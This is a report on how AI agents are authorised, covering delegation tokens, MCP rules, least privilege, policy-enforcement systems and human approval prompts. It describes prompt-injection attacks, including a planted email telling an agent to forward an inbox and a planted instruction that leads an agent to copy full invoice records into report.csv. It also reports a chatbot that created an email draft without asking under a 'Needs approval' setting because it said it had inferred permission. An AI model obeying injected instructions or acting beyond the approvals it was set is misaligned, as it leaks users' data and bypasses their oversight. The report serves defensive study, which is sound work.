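An ordinary access token identifies Ruth, and often the app that requested it, but it doesn't have to record that anyone is acting for her. Jones and colleagues provide a method called token exchange that can add this. The assistant sends the authorisation server one token that identifies Ruth and another that identifies itself. If its policy allows, the server returns a single token that names both. If the assistant sends only Ruth's token, the most it can get is a token that lets it impersonate her.

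Two fields express the relationship. `may_act`, in Ruth's original token, names a party that is entitled to act for her, and the server can check it before agreeing to the exchange. `act`, in the new token, names the party that is now doing so. A simplified token for Ruth's calendar might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "calendar-login",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "sub": "ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "ruths-assistant" },
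  "scope": "events.read",
  "nbf": 1796133600,
  "exp": 1796137200
}
```

| Field | What it tells the calendar |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The calendar company's authorisation server issued the token. |
| `aud` (audience) | The token is for the calendar, and other services should reject it. |
| `sub` (subject) | The authority in use is Ruth's. |
| `act` (actor) | Her assistant is using it. Without this field, the token would be an impersonation token. |
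| `scope` | The assistant may read events, but not add, move or delete them. |
| `nbf` (not before) | The token starts working at 14:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, counted in seconds from the start of 1970. |
| `exp` (expiry) | It stops working an hour later. |

The server normally signs the token, so changing `events.read` to a wider permission would invalidate the signature. Signing does not prevent theft. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief could read Ruth's calendar until three o'clock. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

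Scopes are short labels, and `events.read` can't express "only December" or "only the times, not what I'm doing". Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 OAuth extension, lets an app send a structured description with or instead of a label. A request to book Ruth's check-up could specify the type of appointment, the number allowed, the latest date and the largest deposit. The consent screen can show her these details, and the token can carry them to the service. However, each service defines which details it understands, so an agent may not be able to send the same request to every dentist.

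### What a valid token proves

If every check succeeds, the calendar can confirm that the authorisation server let this assistant read Ruth's events until three o'clock, but not what she asked the assistant to do. A token that covered bookings would have been just as valid for the unwanted 7.30 appointment, or if text on a web page had tricked the assistant into booking the wrong practice.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues, as Zhou and Zhang do, that systems should check authority at each operation. It also calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three.

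### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials for a wider range of situations than one app and one calendar. They are meant to let any third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. Tobin South, the paper's first author, later edited the OpenID Foundation's paper.

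Their design builds on OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that tells a service who has logged in. It is the technology behind many "sign in with Google" buttons. The company that confirms the login is called an OpenID provider. South and colleagues use three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one OpenID Connect already uses. It carries information about Ruth, and the OpenID provider signs it.
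- The agent-ID token identifies the assistant. It can also describe what the assistant can do, where its limits are and how it relates to other AI systems.
- The delegation token is new. It authorises this assistant to act for Ruth, and she signs it herself. It contains references to the other two tokens, the scope of the grant and the conditions under which it is valid, such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it.

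Ruth first logs in to her OpenID provider and registers the assistant there, although the assistant's maker could do this in the background when she sets it up. She then issues the delegation token. When the assistant contacts a dental practice, the practice can check with the OpenID provider that both identities are genuine, and check Ruth's signature on the delegation.

In a token exchange, the practice would have only the authorisation server's statement that the assistant acts for Ruth. Her signature is more direct evidence. But few people manage their own signing keys, so her phone or a company would probably hold the key for her. The practice would have to trust that phone or company to sign only what she had agreed to.

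The agent-ID token could prevent mistakes that don't involve fraud. South and colleagues describe a text-only agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with a physician's ordinary login. The portal gives the agent everything the physician could see, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the agent's credentials had identified it as text-only, the portal could have flagged the video for human review.

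The delegation token can also include a summary of the agent's goal. A practice that sees "one check-up this month" would have grounds to question a second booking, which it could not get from the calendar token above. But software may well write the summary, and Ruth's signature would be just as valid if the summary misstated what she wanted.

The scheme identifies only agents that present credentials. A browser agent in Ruth's logged-in session presents none, so a practice can't assume that a visitor without an agent-ID token is human. Somebody could also copy a trusted agent's ID and attach it to a different agent. South and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to sign an agent's output together with its ID. This would expose the copy, but any later change to the output, even a harmless one, would invalidate the ID. Their paper gives a design and worked examples, but no results from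 a running system.

### Standards in late 2026

Token exchange and OpenID Connect are established standards, but work specific to AI agents is at an earlier stage, and much of it is drafts and advice.

In a non-binding white paper published by the OpenID Foundation in October 2025, South concludes that current OAuth methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while its user is present. They may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, works unattended or serves several people. South recommends that services replace impersonation with tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

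MCP's authorisation rules are more developed. The protocol originally had no authentication, and its developers added it after feedback from users. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, describes six changes to authorisation, all based on established OAuth and OpenID Connect practice. For example, agents must now check which server sent an authorisation reply whenever the reply names one, and they may not reuse a credential from one authorisation server at another.

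Authorisation is optional in MCP, however, so a tool can comply with the protocol and still accept requests from anyone. The rules also apply only to connections over the web; a tool that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the agent takes its credentials from its environment. Whoever runs the authorisation server decides how it works, so complying with MCP does not guarantee a token with an `act` field. The rules build on OAuth 2.1, an update of OAuth that the July version still cites as a draft.

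A tool that an agent connects to must often fetch data from a company such as Salesforce, and it needs separate authorisation there. South reported in 2025 that developers often built their own arrangements for this step. The July rules forbid a tool to pass along tokens that were not issued for it, which rules out the simplest shortcut.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has received several proposals about agents. Anyone can submit a draft, and drafts lapse after about six months unless somebody renews them. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal from April, addresses a gap in token exchange. Existing standards provide the `act` field, but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token or to state whether the actor is an AI agent or some other program. The first version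 was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

Another IETF proposal, Web Bot Auth, is for agents that browse ordinary websites. The agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so a site can tell which company's agent is visiting. According to South, the agent company Browserbase was working on it in 2025 with Cloudflare and Vercel, which run web infrastructure. The signature would help a dental practice distinguish Ruth's assistant from an anonymous bot, but it would not show that the assistant was acting for Ruth.

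In the United States, NIST has consulted on agent identity but has only begun to set out its approach. Its draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked for views on a possible project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November about the feedback and NIST's next steps. In a new NIST blog series, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October with principles for designing one. These proposals and discussions place no obligations on services or providers.

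### An agent with several users

A token with one `sub` field suits an agent that works for one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer (CFO) whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can read salary data because the CFO can, and it may include somebody's salary in a reply that the whole channel sees. The token does not limit who reads the reply, so it would still pass every check. Its `sub` field names the CFO, its `act` field names the agent, and its scope covers payroll.

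To avoid this, the agent would have to use only information that everyone in the channel is allowed to see. Suppose the CFO can read sales, budgets and salaries, an analyst can read sales and budgets, and a contractor can read only sales. A reply to all three could use only the sales data. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way. Organisations can build their own checks based on each person's role and other attributes, but these quickly become complicated. People can also join the channel after the agent has replied, and they may then see information in earlier replies that they aren't allowed to read.

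An organisation could instead give the agent its own account, with access only to sales data. That would protect the salary data, but the agent would be acting for the organisation and couldn't answer a private question from the CFO about pay. The organisation might need both arrangements and a reliable way to switch between them.

### An agent that keeps working after its user leaves

An agent may also need to keep working after its user's login ends. South describes one that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, HR record and benefits. Access tokens that last an hour, or only as long as the user stays logged in, expire too soon for such work. The agent can use a refresh token to get new access tokens, and Tabata notes that the July version of MCP explains how to request a refresh token. The authorisation server may still decline to issue one.

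South argues that long tasks need a lasting identity for the agent, separate from the user's, so that it can sign in on its own. If the agent needs permission for something unexpected, such as a signing bonus above the company's limit, it can send a request to the right manager's phone and continue with other work. An OpenID standard already covers this kind of approval. A lasting identity is also more valuable to a thief, so South suggests credentials that work for only a fixed number of operations, which would limit the damage even if nobody noticed the theft for a while.

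Permissions tend to build up over a long task. Under MCP's rules, an agent that needs a further permission requests it together with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access partway through. The agent setting up the new employee might start by reading HR records, then ask to create accounts, and then ask to order a laptop. When it orders the laptop, it may still be able to read the records and create accounts. Unless someone separately removes the old permissions, this conflicts with least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs.

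An agent can renew its access token even when the user no longer wants the task done. If a waiting-list slot opens up after Ruth has booked elsewhere, the assistant can still use its refresh token to get a new access token and accept the slot. The server confirms that the grant is still valid, but it has no way to check whether she already has an appointment. Cancelling the grant may not end the agent's access, because under the token exchange standard, revoking one token does not automatically revoke others that the agent has already obtained with it.

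### Tracking, gatekeepers and rival schemes

Letting services know whom an agent acts for also makes its user easier to track. If Ruth's dentist, insurer and calendar all verify her agent through the same OpenID provider, the provider can see which services the agent visits and when. South and colleagues acknowledge that this could support extensive profiling. One remedy is to give Ruth a different pseudonym at each service, so that her dentist and insurer can't match their records by identifier. The OpenID provider would still know that the pseudonyms belong to her.

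Verifiable credentials offer more protection. They are signed digital documents that an agent can present directly, often without contacting the issuer each time, and they can reveal only the facts a service needs. An agent might prove that Ruth's plan covers a check-up without disclosing her policy number. South also mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that can show an agent has permission without revealing its identity. But hiding more information makes a disputed booking harder to trace, so Ruth might have to give up some privacy to be able to challenge one.

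A company that issues identities would also gain power over which agents a service accepts. It could be slow to register a competitor's agent, or charge for doing so, and a practice that trusted only a few large issuers would in effect let them decide which agents it accepted. South warns that the web could divide into one tier for identified, trusted agents and another for everyone else. Organisations can run their own OpenID provider, and verifiable credentials let many different bodies vouch for an agent, but the practice could still refuse an issuer it didn't know. Moving entirely to verifiable credentials would mean rebuilding functions that OpenID Connect already handles well, such as renewing and revoking tokens. South and colleagues therefore think combining the two is often most practical.

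Companies are meanwhile selling their own systems, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and a competing product from the identity company Okta. South found in 2025 that such systems had only limited ability to work together. If that continues, an agent might need dozens of identities, and developers would have to build a separate connection for each, with its own security weaknesses. Vendors can reply that customers are deploying agents now and can't wait for the standards bodies. A company can also install a gateway that translates between a new agent identity and the older credentials its systems expect.

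MCP's use of OAuth is some evidence that the industry can agree on how to issue a token, but the industry has not yet agreed on how the token should describe the agent. McGuinness's draft proposes a way to describe it.

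## How permissions are defined and limited

Someone has to decide a token's scope before a service can check it. Security engineers usually start from least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. But an agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can list those permissions when the user hands over authority.

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. In their example, a report-writing assistant could process the approved records locally, or it could fetch a wider set of records and send them to a hosted analysis service. The hosted plan may need every permission the assistant requests, even though the local plan would produce an equally good report with less disclosure. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that needs only the permissions the user has already granted, and ask for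 more only if it finds none. The agent may have to explore before it can compare plans, so Zhou and Zhang suggest that users first authorise limited exploration, such as listing the files in a folder without opening them.

Even a fixed plan may have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analysed Microsoft's and Google's tables of the operations each permission allows. Xu grouped related operations into tasks, then looked for the smallest grants that would cover each task. On Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's workplace services, about 30% to 33% of tasks had at least two such grants, each allowing something the other did not. On Google's services the figure was 3.2%. The tasks came from the tables and not from agents at work, so deployed agents may face this choice more or less often.

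One of Xu's examples is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One permission that allows this covers 286 operations, including some that change data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations across many more services. A user who fears damage should choose the read-only permission, while one who fears snooping might prefer the other. Microsoft rates nearly all its permissions from 1 to 4 by how much power they carry, but the ratings often don't help a user choose between two permissions. In the two main ways of using Microsoft Graph, 67% to 74% of the competing pairs had the same rating. In one such pair, one permission covered 355 operations and the other covered 11.

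Xu also asked six frontier models to choose among suitable grants, some of them larger than necessary. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, the models chose a grant that contained no smaller suitable grant. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk, which counted operations, changes to data, services reached and administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

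### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is standing power that a program can use for any purpose just by naming its target. For example, a program running under Ruth's account can usually open any file she can, whatever she started it to do. Her assistant has ambient authority too, because its email tool is still available during the dental errand.

A program's permissions can end up serving someone who doesn't have them. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file. One customer named the billing file as the destination. The customer had no permission to change that file,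 but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

According to University of Texas teaching slides on *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler had two sources of authority. It could write to the customer's directory because the customer could, and to the billing file because the system trusted it to keep the accounts. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not on whose behalf it was writing.

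Hardy concluded that computers needed capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and could not have given it one for the billing file.

An AI agent can become a confused deputy through prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction for it in an email or web page that it reads. The attacker has no access to Ruth's mailbox, but her agent does, and if the agent obeys, the attacker can use her authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content directs an agent that acts with the user's authority. Unlike in Hardy's example, where the person giving the compiler its commands caused the misuse, the harmful request here comes from a stranger, and Ruth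 may have asked only for a summary of her inbox.

An agent can't simply ignore what it reads, so the system around it has to apply Zhou and Zhang's distinction between informing a decision and permitting one. If the user has said that the finished report may go to Alice, a trusted directory may supply her address, but a retrieved document can't add Bob as a recipient. The distinction is still needed when a source is limited to short replies, because a plain "yes" is enough to release a confidential draft if the question was whether the draft could leave the company.

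### One email policy, written five ways

Suppose Ruth wants an AI assistant to answer urgent emails from her colleagues. Ruth, her employer or the provider could limit what the assistant may do in several ways, but each leaves something undecided.

| Kind of limit | Policy for the assistant | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Broad scope | Read and send email. | Send the customer list to a stranger. |
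| Limits on a call's arguments | Send only from Ruth's address to addresses at her company, and delete nothing. | Send a colleague Ruth's salary details. |
| Place and time | Read and send email only on the company network, and only until six o'clock today. | Send the customer list to a stranger at five. |
| Several people's consent | Send a reply only if Ruth and her manager both approve it. | Send a harmful reply that both approved without reading. |
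| Data flow | Send information from the payroll folder only to payroll staff. | Give a colleague a wrong answer. |

Scopes are coarse because a service writes one set for all the apps that might connect to it. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counted 10 scopes for Gmail's 79 operations. Scope names can also mislead. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the scope for reading public events, but it covers fewer operations.

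Precise limits can be lost when a system translates them into a scope. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an assistant to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that only specifies permission to send email. Even after checking the credential properly, the mail service would deliver the summary to Bob. To preserve the user's limits, the system must ensure that its credentials and checks allow only actions within the policy the user approved. If a scope can't express a limit, other software has to enforce it before the request reaches the service.

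Arguments are the details supplied with a call to a tool, such as the recipient and subject of an email. Rules often use text patterns to define acceptable arguments, and a small mistake in a pattern can allow many arguments that the rule was meant to block. For example, a pattern that looks for `@work.com` anywhere in an address would also accept an address at `work.com.example.org`.

A permission can depend on the circumstances of each request, such as place and time. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of an employee whose agent may read her mailbox only from inside the corporate network. A delegation could also expire after ten seconds, or be valid only on secure hardware. Ibrahim and Li want systems to check such conditions every time the agent acts, because an ordinary token's contents don't change after the server issues it.

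When several people have a say, the system needs a way to combine their rules. The strictest way is to require everyone's consent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks lasting rules from the organisation, the developer and the user. If a higher-ranked rule forbids an action, no lower-ranked rule can permit it. An explicit permission in a higher-ranked rule is equally final, so if Ruth's employer ranks above her and has expressly allowed a kind of message, her rule against it has no effect.

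Data-flow limits restrict how information can be used after the agent has read it. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems that do this, CaMeL and Fides. CaMeL separates planning from the processing of untrusted data and tracks which values each result depends on. Fides labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and carries the labels through the agent's work. These systems can block a message to a permitted recipient because of where its contents came from, which a rule about recipients cannot do. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful, and that Fides requires someone to label the data sources in advance.

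### A separate decision at each boundary

Zhou and Zhang's report assistant needs separate authorisation to read, process, share and deliver. It also needs several kinds of limit during one job. When it opens the records, the system must check that they are the approved ones. Before delivery, the system must check the contents, the recipient and any approval the user required.

The facts behind a permission can change while the assistant works. While a finished report waits in a queue, the recipient's contact details may change or somebody may withdraw approval. The assistant may also have kept a copy of records it can no longer open. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) makes a related objection to systems that only check permissions, because a call can be permitted after the evidence that justified it has gone out of date.

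A tool can also change what it does while keeping the same name and arguments. An email tool, for example, might start sending messages to an outside company for spell checking. A rule that refers only to the name and arguments would still allow the call, although the data now reaches somebody new. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources an operation may use, the data it may send, the recipients and the changes it may make elsewhere. The check may miss an effect that the contract leaves out, and the system may block legitimate work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't produce.

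### Permissions that are dangerous in combination

An agent that can both read private files and send email outside the company can send a private file to a stranger. If it can't send anything out, it can't leak the files it reads, and if it has seen nothing private, it has little to leak.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the agent can also send email, it may obey and then post the summary as asked. The user sees a finished task and may never learn about the leak. The task didn't require sending email, so under least privilege the agent would not have had that permission.

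Some errands need both permissions, and there are too many combinations to review by hand. Zhu and colleagues counted 79 operations for Gmail and 247 for Slack, so an agent connected to both could pair a Gmail operation with a Slack operation in 79 × 247 = 19,513 ways, not counting longer sequences. Repeating one operation can also cause harm. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Contextual Agent Security* that sending one email may be harmless while flooding people's inboxes is not.

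Permissions can also combine across agents. A company might let one agent read personnel files and another write to customers. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they may be able to if they exchange messages. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations before the agents start work, so that the company can add approvals, tighten checks or divide the permissions differently.

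Once the agents are running, a monitor can record their actions and block forbidden combinations. For example, it might block all outside email after an agent has opened a private file. But the agent then couldn't email a supplier, even about something unrelated to the file. If the monitor instead tracked where private data goes, it could allow the email as long as no private data had gone into it. Both methods depend on the monitor seeing every route by which information can move.

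### Where the rules come from

An expert can write an agent's permission rules by hand, but has to know both the tools and the rule language, and can't foresee every task. Rules loose enough to allow all of a user's tasks will permit more than most of those tasks need. Researchers have therefore tried producing a new policy for each task.

In Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, one language model plans the agent's work and another writes the policy that limits the agent's actions. The policy model receives the user's request, documentation for the tools, and information the developer has chosen to trust, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails, so instructions in them can't influence the policy. It writes a rule for each operation, with a reason in plain language. Ordinary software then checks every proposed action against the rules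 and, if it blocks one, returns the reason to the agent. The developer can also ask the user to approve the policy before work starts.

Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user called Alice, who asks her agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The policy forbids deletion, giving the reason "We are not deleting any emails in this task." It lets the agent send email from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent". This would block a reply with the subject "Server down", but would let the agent send a colleague something Alice didn't want if it put "urgent" in the subject line. The stated reason matches the rule, so to find the problem a reviewer has to compare the rule with what Alice asked for.

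Keeping untrusted text away from the policy model also limits what it can anticipate. If Alice asks her agent to carry out the tasks in her manager's email, the model can't know which permissions those tasks require. Progent deals with this by updating its policy during the task:

1. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request. For the to-do list, they allow only a search for Alice's email.
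2. When the agent learns something new, the model may propose a revised policy.
3. A solver, a program that tests logical statements, works out whether the revised policy would allow any call that the current one forbids.
4. If it would not, Progent applies the revision immediately. Otherwise the revision needs approval.

After reading the to-do list, the agent needs to read other emails and post to Slack, and both require approval. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent can restrict messages to that name without approval. A hidden instruction might cause the model to propose a new permission to send email, but the solver would identify this as an expansion. The set of allowed calls can stay the same or shrink, but it can't grow unless someone approves the change or has set Progent to approve it automatically.

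MiniScope uses a solver, rather than a language model, to choose among the scopes that services already offer. The agent submits its plan, and the solver finds the set of scopes that covers every step with the lowest total, adding up the operations each scope allows. Suppose an errand involves reading and adding calendar events. A reading scope allows 8 operations, and an editing scope that can also read events allows 12. Choosing the narrowest scope for each step would select both, for a total of 20, so the solver selects the editing scope alone, which covers both steps with a total of 12. MiniScope then asks the user for any permission the agent lacks and checks each call against what the user has granted.

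Xu's BigQuery example shows a weakness in counting operations. The count favours the permission that allows 286 operations over the one that allows 565, although only the first can change data. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different measure, but somebody still has to decide whether breadth or the power to change data is worse.

### What the enforcement tests found

Researchers have tested the three systems in quite different ways.

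| System | Test | Tasks completed | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 file and email tasks, run five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.0 on average, against 14.0 with no policy | Refused an inappropriate request to forward emails, which the agent without a policy obeyed |
| Progent | AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | Similar with and without Progent | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |
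| Progent | ASB, with GPT-4o | Similar with and without Progent | Attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9% |
| MiniScope | Synthetic requests for ten real applications | Not the focus of the test | Measured excess permissions, not attacks |

AgentDojo and ASB are collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker has placed instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, and ASB covers ten other settings. In both, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The reduction in the main results therefore came from the rules the language model wrote and the software that enforced them, not from the safeguard against unapproved expansion.

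With only its initial policy, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed that policy and every proposed expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a user would not often have to approve or reject one. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved harmful tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped those attacks too, but the researchers who wrote them knew which tools to trust.

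Conseca's security result is much narrower, because it rests on one planted email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the requests in urgent emails. A fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion did not block the forwarding. The test shows that a policy can treat the same action differently depending on the task, but it does not show how often Conseca would stop other attacks.

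Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope's solver with language models given the same plans and permission lists. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's choice 70% to 83% of the time, and two open-source models matched it 20% to 34% of the time. On average, the models' choices allowed up to 2.19 times as many operations as the solver's, depending on the model and the type of request. The comparison counts the solver's choice as correct, so it measures how well the models minimised the number of operations, not which choice would have been safest. The solver and its checks added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time.

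MiniScope also found that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors Zhu and colleagues examined in 2025 requested more permissions than their listed actions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. Its listed actions only involved reading emails, but its permissions would also have allowed it to change and delete them.

### Policies that misread the task or block useful work

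A model that writes policies can misunderstand the user, just as the agent can. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which frontier models both left out permissions a task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't use. Telling the model to be more cautious would not correct both errors, because it might then leave out more of the permissions the task needs. In the MiniScope tests, commercial models usually gave the agent enough access but often gave it too much, especially when the permissions formed a complicated hierarchy or the task involved several applications.

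*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent's updates may loosen the policy when the agent reads hostile content. Progent's approval step prevents this only if whoever approves the changes recognises the bad ones. The same paper argues that writing the rules by hand remains error-prone, even with tools that check for mistakes.

Tight limits can also stop the agent from doing its job. When Tsai and Bagdasarian blocked every action that would change something, the agent completed none of the 20 tasks, all of which involved changes. With either Conseca or the fixed policy against deletion, it completed about two fewer tasks on average than it did without limits. Both blocked actions that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way to finish. Gemini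 1.5 Pro is an old model, and a more capable agent might have found one. Tsai and Bagdasarian also wrote the tasks themselves, so the results may not carry over to everyday use.

A user who meets too many refusals may give the agent broader access. Zhu and colleagues report that people who set up their own agents often grant them full privileges for convenience. Zhou and Zhang therefore want tests to count the legitimate actions a system refuses as well as the forbidden ones it allows. Otherwise, a system that blocks everything would get a perfect security score.

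### Limits in software and limits in instructions

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do. A user can write "never email anyone outside the company" in its instructions, and the agent will usually comply. But the model also reads emails from strangers, which may contain conflicting instructions, and it may follow those instead. Software outside the model can enforce the rule by blocking any email to an outside address.

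Experiments support enforcing limits in software rather than relying on instructions to the agent. On the ASB benchmark, Shi and colleagues tested three defences that relied on wording or formatting, such as repeating the user's task after each tool result or telling the agent to ignore all other commands. None reduced attacks by much. Ibrahim and Li also argue that instructions alone can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools.

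Training a model to resist attacks works better. With no added defence, Claude Sonnet 4 followed 6.8% of the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist them, followed 4.8%. Progent, which adds external checks, lowered these rates to 0.5% and 0.3%, so the checks helped even though both models were already fairly resistant.

Removing tools from the agent is also a software limit, but a crude one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers control which tools an agent had but did not check each call by default. An agent that needs email to answer a colleague could then email anyone. Shi and colleagues tested a defence that removed the tools a task didn't seem to need. It blocked more useful work than Progent and let more attacks succeed, because it could only remove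 a tool or allow every use of it.

Instructions can cover things that permission rules can't easily express, such as Ruth's dislike of early appointments after a late flight. Progent can't prevent an attack that stays within the task's permissions, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to choose one legitimate product over another. It also can't stop the agent from giving Ruth false information, because it checks only tool calls, not the text of answers. For these problems, the user still depends on the model's judgement.

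Checks on tool calls also work only if software can inspect the calls. If a provider builds a tool into the agent, calls to it may bypass a check placed between the agent and outside services. Agents that work through a browser are even harder to check, because a click has no field for a recipient or an amount. Shi and colleagues leave such agents to future work. Zhou and Zhang describe a possible solution called ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests and links actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. A rule against purchases can then stop an agent that only clicks on buttons, provided somebody has correctly identified which requests make a purchase.

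## When the agent must ask, and how authority is withdrawn

Rules written in advance can't settle every case, so many agents also stop and ask. Ruth can give permission in two ways. A standing grant covers a whole class of actions before any of them comes up, such as adding appointments to her calendar. An approval covers a single action the agent has already worked out. Approvals take more of her attention because each one interrupts her, but they let her judge the actual action rather than ones she hasn't seen yet.

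Commercial agents differ in when they ask for permission and what users can allow in advance. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five of them in May and June. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and there seemed to be no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, the researchers could not set any permissions. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval", but under "Needs approval" it sometimes acted without asking. For example, it created an email draft, and when the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

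### The case for asking every time

Requiring an agent to ask before every action lets a person stop the bad ones, but only if that person is paying attention, understands the request and can still change the outcome.

The best data on attention comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which originally asked permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the figure had reached 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they push back when a question seems worth reading.

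Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may explain why they caught so little but doesn't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were low throughout. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces such prompts.

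People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible shift from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

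Asking a person to approve more actions can reduce protection if it exhausts their attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The person reads all five carefully in the first case, but in the second may approve a malicious action after hundreds of harmless ones. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire out human reviewers.

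Even an attentive person may not understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain any code.

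The danger may also come from earlier steps that the approval prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

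Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each approve or refuse 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
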